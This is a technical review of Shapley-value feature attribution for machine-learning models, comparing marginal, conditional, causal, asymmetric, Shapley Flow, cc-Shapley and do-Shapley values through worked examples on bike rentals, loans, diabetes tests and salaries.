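Causal Shapley values, asymmetric Shapley values and Shapley Flow are all based on the view that an explanation of a model should reflect how its features affect each other. Janzing and colleagues disagree, arguing that marginal Shapley values are already the causally correct ones and can be computed without a causal graph of the features.

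### The case for leaving the graph out

Janzing and colleagues start from the view that the algorithm is what needs explaining. Its output is the number that the computer returns, not the event that the number predicts. In the bike example, the output is the forecast of rentals.

An algorithm's inputs are also distinct from the features they record. The temperature outdoors is one variable, and the number in the temperature field is another. The two normally agree, but anyone can type a different number into the field without changing the temperature outdoors.

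To find out what the known features contribute, we set their fields to the values in the case being explained. No arrow runs from one field to another, so the remaining fields keep the joint distribution they have in the data, including any correlations among themselves. If $Y$ is the algorithm's output, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. The only causal knowledge in this derivation is that the inputs cause the output, which is true of every program. It makes no difference whether season affects temperature or temperature affects season. Janzing and colleagues therefore object to efforts to improve Shapley software by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately. On their argument, the marginal expectation that the software used as an approximation was the right quantity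 all along.

They also ran simulations with linear models, where they took a feature's true contribution to be its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal values came closer to this than conditional values did, both on artificial data and on sensor data from smartphones. Chen and colleagues note that this is also the formula for the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. Marginal values could therefore differ from it only through sampling error, so the simulations illustrate the argument but add no evidence for it.

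### What the critics dispute

Heskes and colleagues accept the argument up to the point where it separates inputs from features. They choose not to separate them because they want the explanation to include influences that reach the model through other features. Wang and colleagues use the sprinkler graph to make a similar objection. If a model predicts slippery pavement from the sprinkler and the wetness of the pavement, marginal Shapley values give season no credit, although a change of season would change the prediction.

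A defender of marginal values can agree with all of this. If a clerk enters the wrong season, the prediction stays the same. If the season itself had been different, the sprinkler and the pavement would probably have been different too, and so would the prediction. The effect of the clerk's mistake depends only on the program, while the effect of a real change of season also depends on how the season affects the program's other inputs.

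Setting inputs freely is harder to defend, because it produces impossible combinations, such as the never-married husbands that Frye and colleagues object to. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) replies that the problem is practical, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, and that analysts can often fix it at least in part. He leaves the fix to later work. Collecting more data won't help with one of his own examples, a person under 16 with a driving licence, because the new data won't include such a person.

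Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two features are always equal, and that one model returns $x_1$ while another returns $x_2$. The models agree on every case that can occur. For an output of 1, marginal values give the whole 1/2 to the feature the model returns, while conditional values give 1/4 to each feature in both models. Telling the models apart matters to someone who worries that the link between the features might break, because the models would then disagree, but not to someone who cares only about predictions for real cases.

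Rozenfeld also criticizes conditional values for conflating correlation with causation. In the bike example, a causes-first order gives 10 to season and 20 to temperature if season causes temperature, and 0 to season and 30 to temperature if temperature causes season. The conditional values are the averages of these, 5 for season and 25 for temperature. He concludes that conditional values combine the effects of arrows in both directions, whether or not either arrow exists.

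The arithmetic is correct, but it only restates that a Shapley value averages over orders. The objection applies to anyone who interprets the 5 as an effect of season, but not to someone who interprets it as the information that season provides about the forecast, since correlated features carry information about each other even when no arrow connects them in the causal graph.

Frye and colleagues describe their aim as "quite distinct" from that of Janzing and colleagues. They accept that ordinary Shapley values can explain the steps from features to inputs to output, and say that asymmetric values add the causal structure of the data. So the two groups disagree about which question an explanation should answer, but hardly at all about the derivation.

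### Loan applicants and cancer genes

Chen and colleagues tested how much the question matters. Their first experiment used records from LendingClub, a site where people lend to each other. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a borrower would default, and computed marginal and conditional Shapley values for each applicant. They then ranked each applicant's features by these values, set the features to their averages one at a time, up to ten of them, and recorded the predicted log odds of default after each step. (Log odds are the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment.)

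Changing features in the order given by marginal Shapley values lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional ranking. Conditional values gave some of the credit to correlated features that had little effect on the model's output, so changing those features lowered the predicted risk only slightly.

This result was certain in advance. In a logistic regression the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, so the marginal value of feature $i$ is

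$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is its weight and $\mu_i$ its average. That is exactly how far the log odds fall when the feature moves to its average, so no ranking can do better than one that takes the largest $\phi_i$ first. Chen and colleagues give this explanation themselves. The experiment shows clearly what marginal values measure, but it couldn't have favoured conditional values.

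Changing one input while holding the others fixed misses the effects that a real change would have through those other inputs. Suppose a higher income would lower an applicant's log odds of default by 0.2 directly, and by another 0.3 because she could pay off debts. Changing only the income field captures the 0.2 reduction, but earning the higher income would lower the log odds by 0.5.

For their second experiment, Chen and colleagues used measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity and some noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and discard the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values identified more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. The lasso may well discard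 a gene that is a real cause, and the marginal value of that gene is then zero.

Marginal values for an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, worked about as well as conditional values. The researcher can therefore deal with correlated genes when choosing the model and still explain that model by the features it uses.

### Do explanation boundaries reconcile the two sides?

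Wang and colleagues claim that explanation boundaries settle the dispute, because each side's values are true to a different model.

This works for the marginal and asymmetric values in the bike example, which appear at the graph's two boundaries. But the conditional and causal values, 5 and 25, appear at neither boundary. The artificial graph with imputed copies of the features yields the conditional values, but its "model" includes the procedure for filling in missing values, which is part of neither the forecasting program nor the weather.

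Another problem is that Shapley Flow and marginal values can differ at the boundary next to the model. Wang and colleagues say that marginal values assume a flat graph, in which no feature affects any other, but the derivation by Janzing and colleagues does not make this assumption. In the earlier example $f = x_4^2\,x_5$, where both features copy the same variable, Shapley Flow on the full graph gives 5 and 3 to their arrows into the model. Marginal values with the same baseline give 4 to each feature, regardless of what affects it.

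An explanation of how the program uses $x_4$ and $x_5$ shouldn't depend on where their values came from, but in Shapley Flow it does. Explanation boundaries are a good way to specify which system an explanation covers. They don't reproduce every method's attributions, and the user still has to choose the system.

### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

Both sides explain a model's output, either from its inputs alone or from the way the world produces those inputs. A third possibility is to explain the outcome the model predicts, such as whether a patient has diabetes. The model is then only a tool for learning about the outcome, and nobody doubts that causal relations in the world are relevant.

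Janzing also uses a causal graph when the target is a variable in the world. In work on intrinsic contributions, Janzing and colleagues describe three people who write a document in turn, each adding a section. The second author wrote one section but could have changed two, because she also received the first. Someone dividing up royalties might credit her with one section, while someone looking for whoever let an error through might hold her responsible for two. Janzing and colleagues conclude that different notions of causal influence coexist for good reasons.

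Under some conditions, changing a model's inputs does reveal what causes the outcome. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study the average change in a prediction when one feature switches from 0 to 1 and the others stay as they are. They prove that this average differs from zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that:

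- the features include no effects of the outcome;
- no relevant variable is hidden;
- the model has learned the true conditional probabilities;
- every independence in the data follows from the causal graph.

The analyst needs to know only that each feature comes before the outcome, which is often much easier to establish than how the features affect each other.

Hidden variables weaken the result. Ice cream sales can predict drownings because both rise in hot weather. If temperature is missing from the data, a model will respond to ice cream sales instead. Cheng and colleagues accept such features as substitutes for the hidden cause, but they consider a causal interpretation impossible if a hidden direct cause has no causes or effects among the features.

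Medical diagnosis often violates the requirement that no feature be an effect of the outcome, because test results are effects of the disease.

### A large breakfast before a blood test

In their example of the patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test, Martin and Haufe model the glucose reading as

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and 15 percent of patients have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent causes of the reading, which is therefore a collider.

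From these assumptions we can calculate the best possible prediction:

$$P(Y=1\mid G,C) \approx \text{sigmoid}\big(0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109.3)\big)$$

Carbohydrates have a negative sign because a good model subtracts the effect of breakfast, much as a shopkeeper subtracts the weight of the container.

Suppose a patient has $C = 100$ and $G = 140$. Knowing only the reading raises the probability of diabetes from 15 to 61 percent, while knowing only the breakfast leaves it at 15 percent. Knowing both lowers it to 2 percent, because after such a breakfast we expect a reading of 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, and 140 is closer to 125.

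Conditional Shapley values average over the two orders, so in percentage points

$$\phi_C = \tfrac12(15-15) + \tfrac12(2-61) \approx -30, \qquad \phi_G = \tfrac12(61-15) + \tfrac12(2-15) \approx 17$$

Carbohydrates appear to protect against diabetes because of collider bias, an association that arises only from conditioning on a common effect. A reader could easily conclude that the protection is real.

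Causal Shapley values still give carbohydrates a negative attribution, because the do-operator doesn't change the model's own correction for breakfast. Setting the reading to 140 leaves breakfasts at their usual sizes, and the model's average output is then 73 percent. Observing the reading gave 61 percent because high readings are more common after large breakfasts. Adding the true breakfast lowers the output from 73 to 2, so carbohydrates get about −35, which is further below zero than before.

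The value −35 accurately describes the model, which lowers its prediction when carbohydrates rise and the reading is held fixed. The model is right to do so, but it would be a mistake to treat this relationship as a fact about diabetes.

### Setting the context but observing the feature

Martin and Haufe propose cc-Shapley values, short for "causal context", which treat the feature under study differently from the features already known. They set the known features with the do-operator and only observe the one under study:

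$$\phi^{cc}_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid x_i,\,do(x_S)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid do(x_S)\big]\Big)$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, not the model's prediction. Setting the glucose reading from outside gives no information about diabetes or breakfast, so carbohydrates remain uninformative and get 0. Nothing in the example affects breakfast, so setting it is the same as observing it, and glucose keeps its conditional value of 17.

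| Method | Carbohydrates | Glucose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −39 | 26 | −13 |
| Conditional | −30 | 17 | −13 |
| Causal | −35 | 23 | −13 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 0 | −13 | −13 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 17 | 17 |

The values are in percentage points. Those from the first four methods add up to the fall from 15 to 2 percent, apart from a small rounding discrepancy in the causal row. The cc-Shapley values do not, because their formula is not built from a single value function. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that these values lack efficiency, the property of adding up to the total change.

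The consequence is serious for this patient, because the probability of diabetes is far below average but the only credit in the explanation is positive. That credit averages the 46 points that the reading adds when breakfast is unknown and the 13 it subtracts when breakfast is known. The asymmetric values describe this patient better, because they show that the reading is reassuring after such a breakfast. The cc-Shapley values are more useful for studying how a feature relates to the disease across many patients.

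That use has clear benefits when the feature does cause the disease. In another artificial example from Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and it also raises blood glucose and average blood sugar. Conditional values give a high index negative credit overall, because the index offers an explanation other than diabetes for a given blood result. The cc-Shapley value for a high index equals its contribution to predicting diabetes when the index is used alone, and is correctly positive.

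Looking at each feature alone is a simpler way to avoid collider bias, but it misses features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe give the example $Y = X_1X_2$, where each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. They say that neither feature is informative alone, but this is wrong because learning that $X_1 = 1$ raises the expected outcome from 1/4 to 1/2. The XOR function would be a correct example.

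For their test on real data, Martin and Haufe used measurements of proteins in single cells, published by Karen Sachs and colleagues in 2005. They kept eight proteins, each with three levels of concentration, and predicted the level of one, PKA, from the other seven. They treated the causal graph as known and trained a model to predict each protein's level from its direct causes.

For the protein Jnk, conditional and cc-Shapley values both agreed with the association between Jnk and PKA when no other protein is considered. The proteins PKC and P38 are connected to PKA through several colliders. A high level of PKC, considered alone, is associated with slightly more PKA, but its conditional values were mixed or even negative, and many high levels of P38 also had negative conditional values. The cc-Shapley values stayed closer to the single-protein results and kept the slight positive association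 for PKC.

This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that the new values are more accurate. Martin and Haufe computed both kinds of value on 10,000 data points simulated from their fitted causal model, so the test data were guaranteed to follow the assumed graph. There is also no independent measure of each protein's true importance. Agreement with single-protein results counts as success here, even though those results are supposed to be incomplete.

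### An auditor, a loan applicant and a scientist

An auditor who asks whether a program uses a particular input needs marginal Shapley values, which are zero for any input the program ignores. A zero in one case doesn't prove that the program ignores the input, because in a linear model a feature at its average value has a value of zero however large its weight. The auditor therefore has to look at many cases.

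Marginal values can't detect whether a model reconstructs a forbidden feature from the others. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. The index still received credit under conditional values because it correlates with waist circumference and the other inputs. They suggest using conditional values to detect such hidden dependence, but add that a simple check of correlations can also find it. Neither method shows whether the influence is legitimate. To decide that, the auditor has to say which routes from the sensitive feature to the prediction are acceptable, which requires at least part of a causal graph.

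Marginal values also show a person refused a loan which entries on the form counted against her. They don't show her what to do next, because a real change in her income or debts would affect other entries. Causal Shapley values include such effects but average them over cases in which her other circumstances are unknown, even though the bank knows them. She would learn more from simulating the effects of one specific change, starting from her actual circumstances.

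For a scientist, the choice depends on whether the aim is to predict the outcome or to change it. Conditional values helped to find the genes behind the artificial drug response, but every relevant gene there was a cause of the response. When some features are effects of the disease being predicted, conditional values can reverse the sign of a real association, and cc-Shapley values are safer if the graph is right. A scientist who wants to change the outcome needs to know how setting each feature would affect the outcome itself, which do-Shapley values measure. In the breakfast example, they give both features a value of zero, because neither skipping breakfast nor lowering the glucose reading would cure diabetes.

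## How much causal knowledge each method needs

Few analysts can draw a complete causal graph of their features. Asymmetric Shapley values need only one known cause, while Shapley Flow needs every arrow in the graph. The table also includes do-Shapley values, which are closely related to causal Shapley values but explain the real outcome instead of the model's prediction.

| Method | What the analyst has to know | What the analyst has to estimate from data |
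|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Nothing about causes | Nothing beyond a sample of rows |
| Conditional | Nothing about causes | The unknown features given the known ones, for every coalition |
| Asymmetric | Any partial order, even one cause and its effect | The same as for conditional values |
| Causal | Ordered groups of features, and whether the features in each group share a hidden cause or affect each other | Each group given the earlier groups |
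| Shapley Flow | Every arrow between features | A function for every feature, and the noise in every case |
| do-Shapley | Every arrow, including those to the outcome, and every hidden common cause | The effect of every coalition on the outcome |

Causal Shapley values need more causal knowledge than asymmetric values do. An analyst who knows only that genes affect tumour stage can leave age unranked and still compute asymmetric values. Causal Shapley values, in the form that Heskes and colleagues implemented, need the features in ordered groups, so the analyst has to assign age to a group as well. Grouping age with stage would treat any correlation between genes and age as an effect of genes on age. Grouping it with genes would treat its remaining correlation with stage as an effect of age on stage, and the analyst would still have to explain why age and genes are correlated.

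### Groups of features in causal order

Heskes and colleagues think it hardly realistic to expect practitioners to specify a full causal model, so they use a causal chain graph. This graph groups together features that the analyst can't put in causal order. Undirected lines join the features within a group, and arrows run from earlier groups to later ones. In the bike-rental experiment, the groups were trend, season and weather.

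For each group with more than one feature, the analyst also has to say why its features are correlated beyond what the earlier groups explain. The sine and cosine that encode the season both come from the date, and changing one directly wouldn't change the other, so a common cause is the natural choice. For the weather variables, Heskes and colleagues chose mutual influence.

Their Theorem 1 turns this information into a formula that contains no do-operator. Let $\tau$ be a group and $pa(\tau)$ the features in the groups with arrows into it. Let $\mathcal{T}_c$ contain the groups whose features share a hidden cause, and $\mathcal{T}_m$ the groups whose features affect each other. Then

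$$P(X_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S)) = \prod_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}_c} P\big(X_{\tau\cap\bar S}\mid X_{pa(\tau)\cap\bar S},\,x_{pa(\tau)\cap S}\big)\;\prod_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}_m} P\big(X_{\tau\cap\bar S}\mid X_{pa(\tau)\cap\bar S},\,x_{pa(\tau)\cap S},\,x_{\tau\cap S}\big)$$

The only difference between the two products is the term $x_{\tau\cap S}$, the known features in the same group.

The proof applies the rules of the do-calculus group by group. Setting a feature in a later group can't affect an earlier one, so rule 3 removes that intervention. Rule 2 says that setting a feature in an earlier group has the same effect as observing it. For features in the same group, rule 3 applies again if they share a hidden common cause, and rule 2 applies if they affect each other.

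If an analyst puts all the features into one group, the formula gives marginal Shapley values when the analyst attributes their dependence to a hidden common cause, and conditional Shapley values when the analyst attributes it to mutual influence. So an analyst who can't put the features in any causal order still has to make a causal claim to choose between these two older methods.

### Drawing the samples

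To compute $v(S)$, Heskes and colleagues draw samples one group at a time:

1. Fix the features in $S$ at their values in the case to be explained, and begin with the earliest group.
2. If the group has a hidden common cause, draw its unknown features given the values in the earlier groups. Ignore the known features in the group itself.
3. If its features affect each other, draw the unknown ones together, given the earlier groups and the known features in the group. Gibbs sampling, which redraws one feature at a time given the current values of the others, is one way to do this.
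4. Go on to the next group, using the values just drawn.
5. After the last group, run the model. Repeat many times and average the outputs.

Suppose the cosine and the temperature are known. The algorithm draws a trend value from the data's overall distribution, then a sine value given only that trend. Finally, it draws feeling temperature, wind and humidity given the trend, both season variables and the known temperature.

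The published pseudocode contradicts the theorem in step 2, where it draws each unknown feature separately. Features with a hidden common cause stay correlated until someone sets them, so they should be drawn jointly. For example, suppose two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, a hidden cause makes them always equal, and the model returns 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The average prediction is 0, but drawing the features separately gives 1/2. The error makes no difference if the model adds up a separate function of each feature and no later group depends on the features drawn separately.

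The result also depends on the distribution that the analyst fits. In the bike data, the trend is the number of days since the start of 2011, which determines the time of year exactly. The sine and cosine should therefore add nothing once the trend is known, and they should get no credit in a causes-first order. Yet the cosine got most of the credit in the asymmetric explanations of the two example days. This happened because the fitted Gaussian distribution captures only linear relations, and the correlation between the day number and the cosine is almost exactly zero over two whole years. The explanation looks sensible partly because the fitted distribution misses the cosine's dependence on the trend, which the assumed order includes.

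Theorem 1 allows hidden common causes within a group but assumes that there are none between groups. This is safe for the calendar, since nothing that affects the weather also affects the date. It is less safe for the earlier salary example, in which education affects seniority, because a wealthy family might help someone to get a doctorate and, later, a promotion. A chain graph can't represent both an arrow and a hidden cause between the same two features. If education comes in an earlier group than seniority, the formula treats their whole correlation as an effect of education. If they share a group with a hidden cause, the formula treats education as having no effect on seniority.

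### One data set, several answers

When both are present, the data may not determine the credit. The following example adapts one from Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*. Let $X_1$ be education, $X_2$ seniority and $U$ an unrecorded measure of family wealth, all as departures from their averages. Suppose that

$$X_1 = U, \qquad X_2 = b\,X_1 + (0.5-b)\,U + N$$

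where $N$ is independent noise and $b$ is the effect of education on seniority. In any data set, education equals $U$, so the second equation reduces to $X_2 = 0.5X_1 + N$ whatever $b$ is. Even unlimited data on education and seniority can't reveal $b$.

Setting education breaks its link with wealth, so the mean of $U$ is 0 and the mean of $X_2$ is $b\,x_1$. This example uses the numbers from the bike example, $f = 10x_2$, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, but the output is now in thousands of dollars of salary above the average. Then $v(\{1\})$ is $20b$, and education's causal Shapley value is half of that.

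| Effect of education on seniority ($b$) | Credit of education | Credit of seniority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (education explains the whole correlation) | 5 | 25 |
| 0 (wealth explains it) | 0 | 30 |
| −0.5 (education delays promotion, and wealth more than makes up for it) | −5 | 35 |

All three causal models have the same graph and fit the same data. The credits add up to 30 in every row, so checking the total wouldn't reveal a problem. Education is an exact copy of wealth here only to keep the arithmetic short; the effect would still be unidentifiable if education varied among equally wealthy families.

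### Explaining the outcome itself

Do-Shapley values come from Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*. Their example is a video streaming company that wants to know why customers stay. It has data on sales calls, discounts, advertising, reported bugs and five other features. An analyst can run a model on any input, but nobody can enter a chosen combination of discounts and bugs into the world and read off whether a customer stays. The value function is

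$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

where $Y$ is the real outcome. Replacing $Y$ with the model's output $f(X)$ gives causal Shapley values. As Martin and Haufe point out, this small change matters most when the outcome causes the features, because the model's output is an effect of its inputs even if the real outcome isn't.

Jung and colleagues derive these values from four axioms:

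- the credits add up to the expected outcome when every feature is set (with the average outcome as zero);
- a feature that has no effect on the outcome, whatever else is set, gets nothing;
- two features with the same effect in every context get the same credit;
- the credits of any set of features approximate the effect of setting that set, in the sense of a weighted least-squares fit.

They prove that only do-Shapley values satisfy all four axioms. Shapley's theorem takes a value function as given, but this one also determines the value function. However, each axiom already refers to the effects of interventions, so the theorem helps someone who wants to divide up those effects. It gives no reason to prefer them to, say, the information that a feature provides.

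Estimating the effects is harder than for causal Shapley values, because the analyst can't run the outcome on chosen inputs. The traditional way is to derive an estimand, a formula for the effect that contains only quantities from observational data. In the salary example, age affects education as well as salary, and the estimand for setting education to $e$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(e)] = \mathbb{E}_A\big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid e, A]\big]$$

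An analyst would fit a model of salary given education and age, then average its output over the ages of the whole workforce. Setting seniority needs a different formula, which averages over education as well as age.

Jung and colleagues combined two ways of estimating such effects. One predicts the outcome from the features, and the other reweights the observed cases to imitate an experiment. The combined estimator converges to the right answer if either part is correct. They tested it on artificial data with three features and up to 1,000 cases. On three graphs, its feature rankings had correlations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 with the true do-Shapley rankings, while conditional Shapley values scored −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52. The low scores confirm that conditional values measure something other than do-Shapley values, but they don't show that conditional values are bad estimates of what they are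 meant to measure.

### One causal model in place of many formulas

With 20 features there are more than a million coalitions, and each may need its own estimand and its own fitted models. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, by Álvaro Parafita and colleagues, instead uses a single structural causal model for all of them. The analyst supplies the graph and trains a function for every variable until the model reproduces the distribution of the data. To estimate $v(S)$, the analyst replaces the functions that generate the features in $S$ with constants, draws samples from the altered model and averages the outcome.

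The trained functions don't have to match the real ones if the effect is identifiable, because every causal model with the right graph and the right data distribution, including the trained one, then gives the same answer. If the effect isn't identifiable, training still produces an answer. In the education example, it would produce one value of $b$, and the resulting credits would look as precise as any others, so users of the method have to check identifiability separately.

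It also requires every combination of feature values to have some chance of occurring. The census data from earlier don't meet this condition because they contain no husbands who have never married.

Parafita and colleagues tested the approach on 30 artificial data sets for which they could calculate the true values. They explained 1,000 cases in each and compared four kinds of causal model. The better a model matched the distribution of the data, the closer its credits came to the true values. A linear model did worst, and flexible neural networks did best. The results were similar when they hid a common cause whose effects were still identifiable. In a larger test with 100 features, training took 16 seconds, and explaining one case with 1,000 random orders took 21 minutes.

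All the trained models received the correct graph, so the tests measure how well the method estimates effects when the causal knowledge is right. Parafita and colleagues didn't compare their results with the estimators of Jung and colleagues, which would have needed manual work for each coalition. The method tested here also lacks the combined estimator's protection against one faulty part, so an error in one variable's function can affect everything downstream.

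Do-Shapley values leave part of an individual outcome unexplained, because $v(N)$ is an average over everyone with the same features. If an employee earns 37,000 dollars above the average and her features account for 30,000, the other 7,000 is unexplained. Parafita and colleagues prove that this remainder can be assigned to the noise in the outcome as its own Shapley value, without changing the features' credits. The proof assumes that the noise is added to the effect of the features and that no hidden cause affects both the features and the outcome.

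### Checking each feature once

Effects can sometimes be identified despite hidden common causes. Jung and colleagues showed that every coalition's effect is identifiable if no feature is connected to one of its own direct effects by a hidden common cause or a chain of them. The effects can therefore be identifiable even when two features that don't affect each other share a hidden cause. This condition is quick to check, but the effects may still be identifiable in a graph that fails it.

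Witter and colleagues proved that do-Shapley values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each feature alone is identifiable. With 20 features, an analyst needs 20 checks instead of about a million, one for each coalition. A standard algorithm, published by Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl in 2006, can do each check using only the graph. Before Witter's theorem, Parafita and colleagues advised checking each new coalition during the calculation and stopping at the first failure, which could waste hours of work.

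The proof uses the known result that an effect is unidentifiable when the graph contains a particular arrangement of arrows and hidden causes, called a hedge. Witter and colleagues show that if a hedge makes the effect of a coalition unidentifiable, the same hedge makes the effect of at least one single feature unidentifiable. That feature is either in the coalition or can affect the outcome only through the coalition.

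In the education example, the check succeeds for seniority and fails for education. The failure affects both features, because seniority's credit includes what it adds after education. Seniority's credit therefore ranges from 25 to 35 in the table above, although the effect of seniority itself isn't in doubt.

Witter and colleagues mention two remedies that often go together, assuming a particular form for the functions and finding an instrumental variable. An instrumental variable affects one feature and has no other connection with the things that feature affects. For education, it could be a lottery for university scholarships. Suppose winners have 1 more unit of education and 0.25 more units of seniority than losers. If the relations are linear, $b$ is 0.25, and the credits are 2.5 and 27.5.

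Recording family wealth would also help, as long as education varies among people from similarly wealthy families. Without new data, the analyst can report a range. If neither education nor wealth ever holds back a promotion, $b$ is between 0 and 0.5, and education's credit is between 0 and 5.

Another option is to leave education out of the explanation and give seniority all 30. Jung and colleagues describe how to redraw a graph for a smaller set of features. But if education also affected a third feature, leaving it out would create a new problem by making it a hidden common cause of that feature and seniority.

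### Recovering the noise for Shapley Flow

Causal Shapley values average over the unknown features, so computing them doesn't require knowing what a particular person's seniority would have been with less education. Shapley Flow does require this, because it changes one arrow at a time for one person and has to keep fixed the part of each feature that its causes don't explain.

Wang and colleagues use XGBoost to fit a function for every feature, then infer the noise. For a continuous feature, they subtract the prediction from the observed value. For a categorical feature, they draw a random number from the observed category's range.

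Shapley Flow treats the noise terms as independent, which rules out hidden common causes anywhere in the graph. If family wealth raised both education and seniority but was missing from the graph, people from wealthy families would tend to have positive noise in both, but Shapley Flow would treat the two noise terms as unrelated.

Subtracting the prediction also assumes that the noise is added to the effect of the causes. In the bike example, season contributes 1 degree and the noise 2, so their arrows get 10 and 20. Suppose instead that the noise multiplies the seasonal effect:

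$$X_2 = 0.5\,X_1\,N$$

with $N$ equal to 1 on average and 3 on this day. The temperature is again 3, and its expected value given the season is again 1. If the season changes first, it adds 10 bikes and the noise adds 20. If the noise changes first, it adds nothing, because the background season is 0, and the season then adds all 30. The average is 20 for season and 10 for the noise, the reverse of the earlier credits. An analyst can detect this mistake by plotting the prediction errors against the season, since multiplied noise makes them larger when the season is far from average.

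For categorical features, part of the result depends on a convention that no data can test. Suppose a feature records type of work as private, public or self-employed, and a person works in the private sector. Given that person's values for the feature's causes, the fitted probabilities of the three categories are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Given the background values, they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. When the noise changes before the causes do, Shapley Flow has to combine the person's noise with the background causes.

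If the ranges are ordered private, public, self-employed, the person's number lies between 0 and 0.5. With the background causes, numbers up to 0.3 still mean private work, and those from 0.3 to 0.7 mean public work. The person stays in the private sector with probability 0.6 and moves to the public sector with probability 0.4. If the ranges are ordered public, self-employed, private, the number lies between 0.5 and 1. The person again stays with probability 0.6 but otherwise becomes self-employed. If the model treats public employees and the self-employed differently, the credits can depend on the order in which the software lists the categories, even though both orders reproduce the same probabilities.

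## Where causal graphs come from and what a wrong one does

Every method that uses a causal graph must be given one. Frye and colleagues call it "exceedingly rare" in machine learning to know the full causal model behind the data, since data sets often have hundreds or thousands of features. Analysts either draw the graph from what they know about the subject or estimate it from the data with a causal discovery algorithm.

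### Drawing a graph by hand

Wang and colleagues drew the graph for their nutrition survey themselves. They put age, race and sex at the top because they come before everything else in time. Arrows run from all three to a poverty index, and from these four features to the health measurements. Some arrows only represent arithmetic, such as those from systolic and diastolic blood pressure to pulse pressure, which is the difference between the two. Wang and colleagues also added nodes for things the survey didn't measure, such as "inflammation", which sits above the white blood cell count and the sedimentation rate.

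The Shapley Flow paper calls its graph an oversimplification and says that the real links between features such as race and the biological measurements are far more complex. For example, the graph has poverty affecting health but not the reverse, although illness can cause people to lose income. A graph without cycles can include both effects only if it has separate nodes for different times.

The added nodes also change how credit is divided. In the example of the 40-year-old, credit moved from serum protein to the "blood protein" node. Without that node, the credit would have stayed with the measured proteins or gone to their causes.

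Van de Wiel and colleagues needed only one constraint, that genes come before tumour stage, and Kelen and colleagues needed only arrows between groups of measurements. Martin and Haufe took their protein graph from the literature. *CAGE* (2024), a method that uses causal Shapley values to explain a model's behaviour across a whole data set, also assumes that the user supplies the causal structure, which can be a chain graph if the user knows only part of the structure.

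### Why data seldom settle the arrows

Take three variables: season, temperature and ice cream sales. Season and sales vary together, but once the temperature is known, season says nothing more about sales. Three different graphs imply exactly this pattern:

- season → temperature → sales
- season ← temperature ← sales
- season ← temperature → sales

We can reject the middle graph because selling ice cream doesn't warm the air, but that knowledge doesn't come from the data. The independences will fit all three graphs equally well however many days we record. Season affects temperature in some of the graphs but not all, so the choice of graph determines whether season should get credit for a forecast that uses temperature.

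Colliders are easier to recognise. When a graph links breakfast and diabetes only through the glucose reading, and both arrows point into glucose, breakfast and diabetes are unrelated until the reading is known. No other arrangement of the arrows produces this pattern.

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, relies on this difference. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes a line whenever a statistical test finds the pair independent, either outright or given some of the other variables. Next it finds colliders, turns their lines into arrows, and adds any arrows that follow from those. Lines that could point either way stay undirected, so the result usually represents several possible graphs.

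PC assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. If one does, controlling for other measured variables can't remove the resulting correlation, so the algorithm leaves a line between the two even when neither directly affects the other.

PC also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose each unit of training raises sales staff's skill by 1, and each unit of skill raises sales by 2, but each unit of training also lowers sales by 2 because it takes up working time. Training and sales are then uncorrelated, so PC removes the line between them. Both are still related to skill, so PC marks skill as a collider and draws an arrow from sales to skill, which is backwards. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but in a small sample a near-cancellation looks the same. This is a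 problem for Shapley Flow, which is most useful when a feature's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

Score-based methods search for a graph that fits the data well with few arrows. Witter and colleagues used one called GRaSP on a large collection of real data sets. GRaSP also leaves the direction of some arrows open, so they used a simple procedure to choose them. They then treated the graphs as the truth, because real data sets don't come with known causal graphs. This is reasonable for testing how accurately an algorithm computes do-Shapley values for a given graph, but it can't show that the graphs are right. The lack of known graphs also makes it hard to measure how well causal discovery works on real data. In 2019 Frye and colleagues called the performance of different discovery methods "highly variable".

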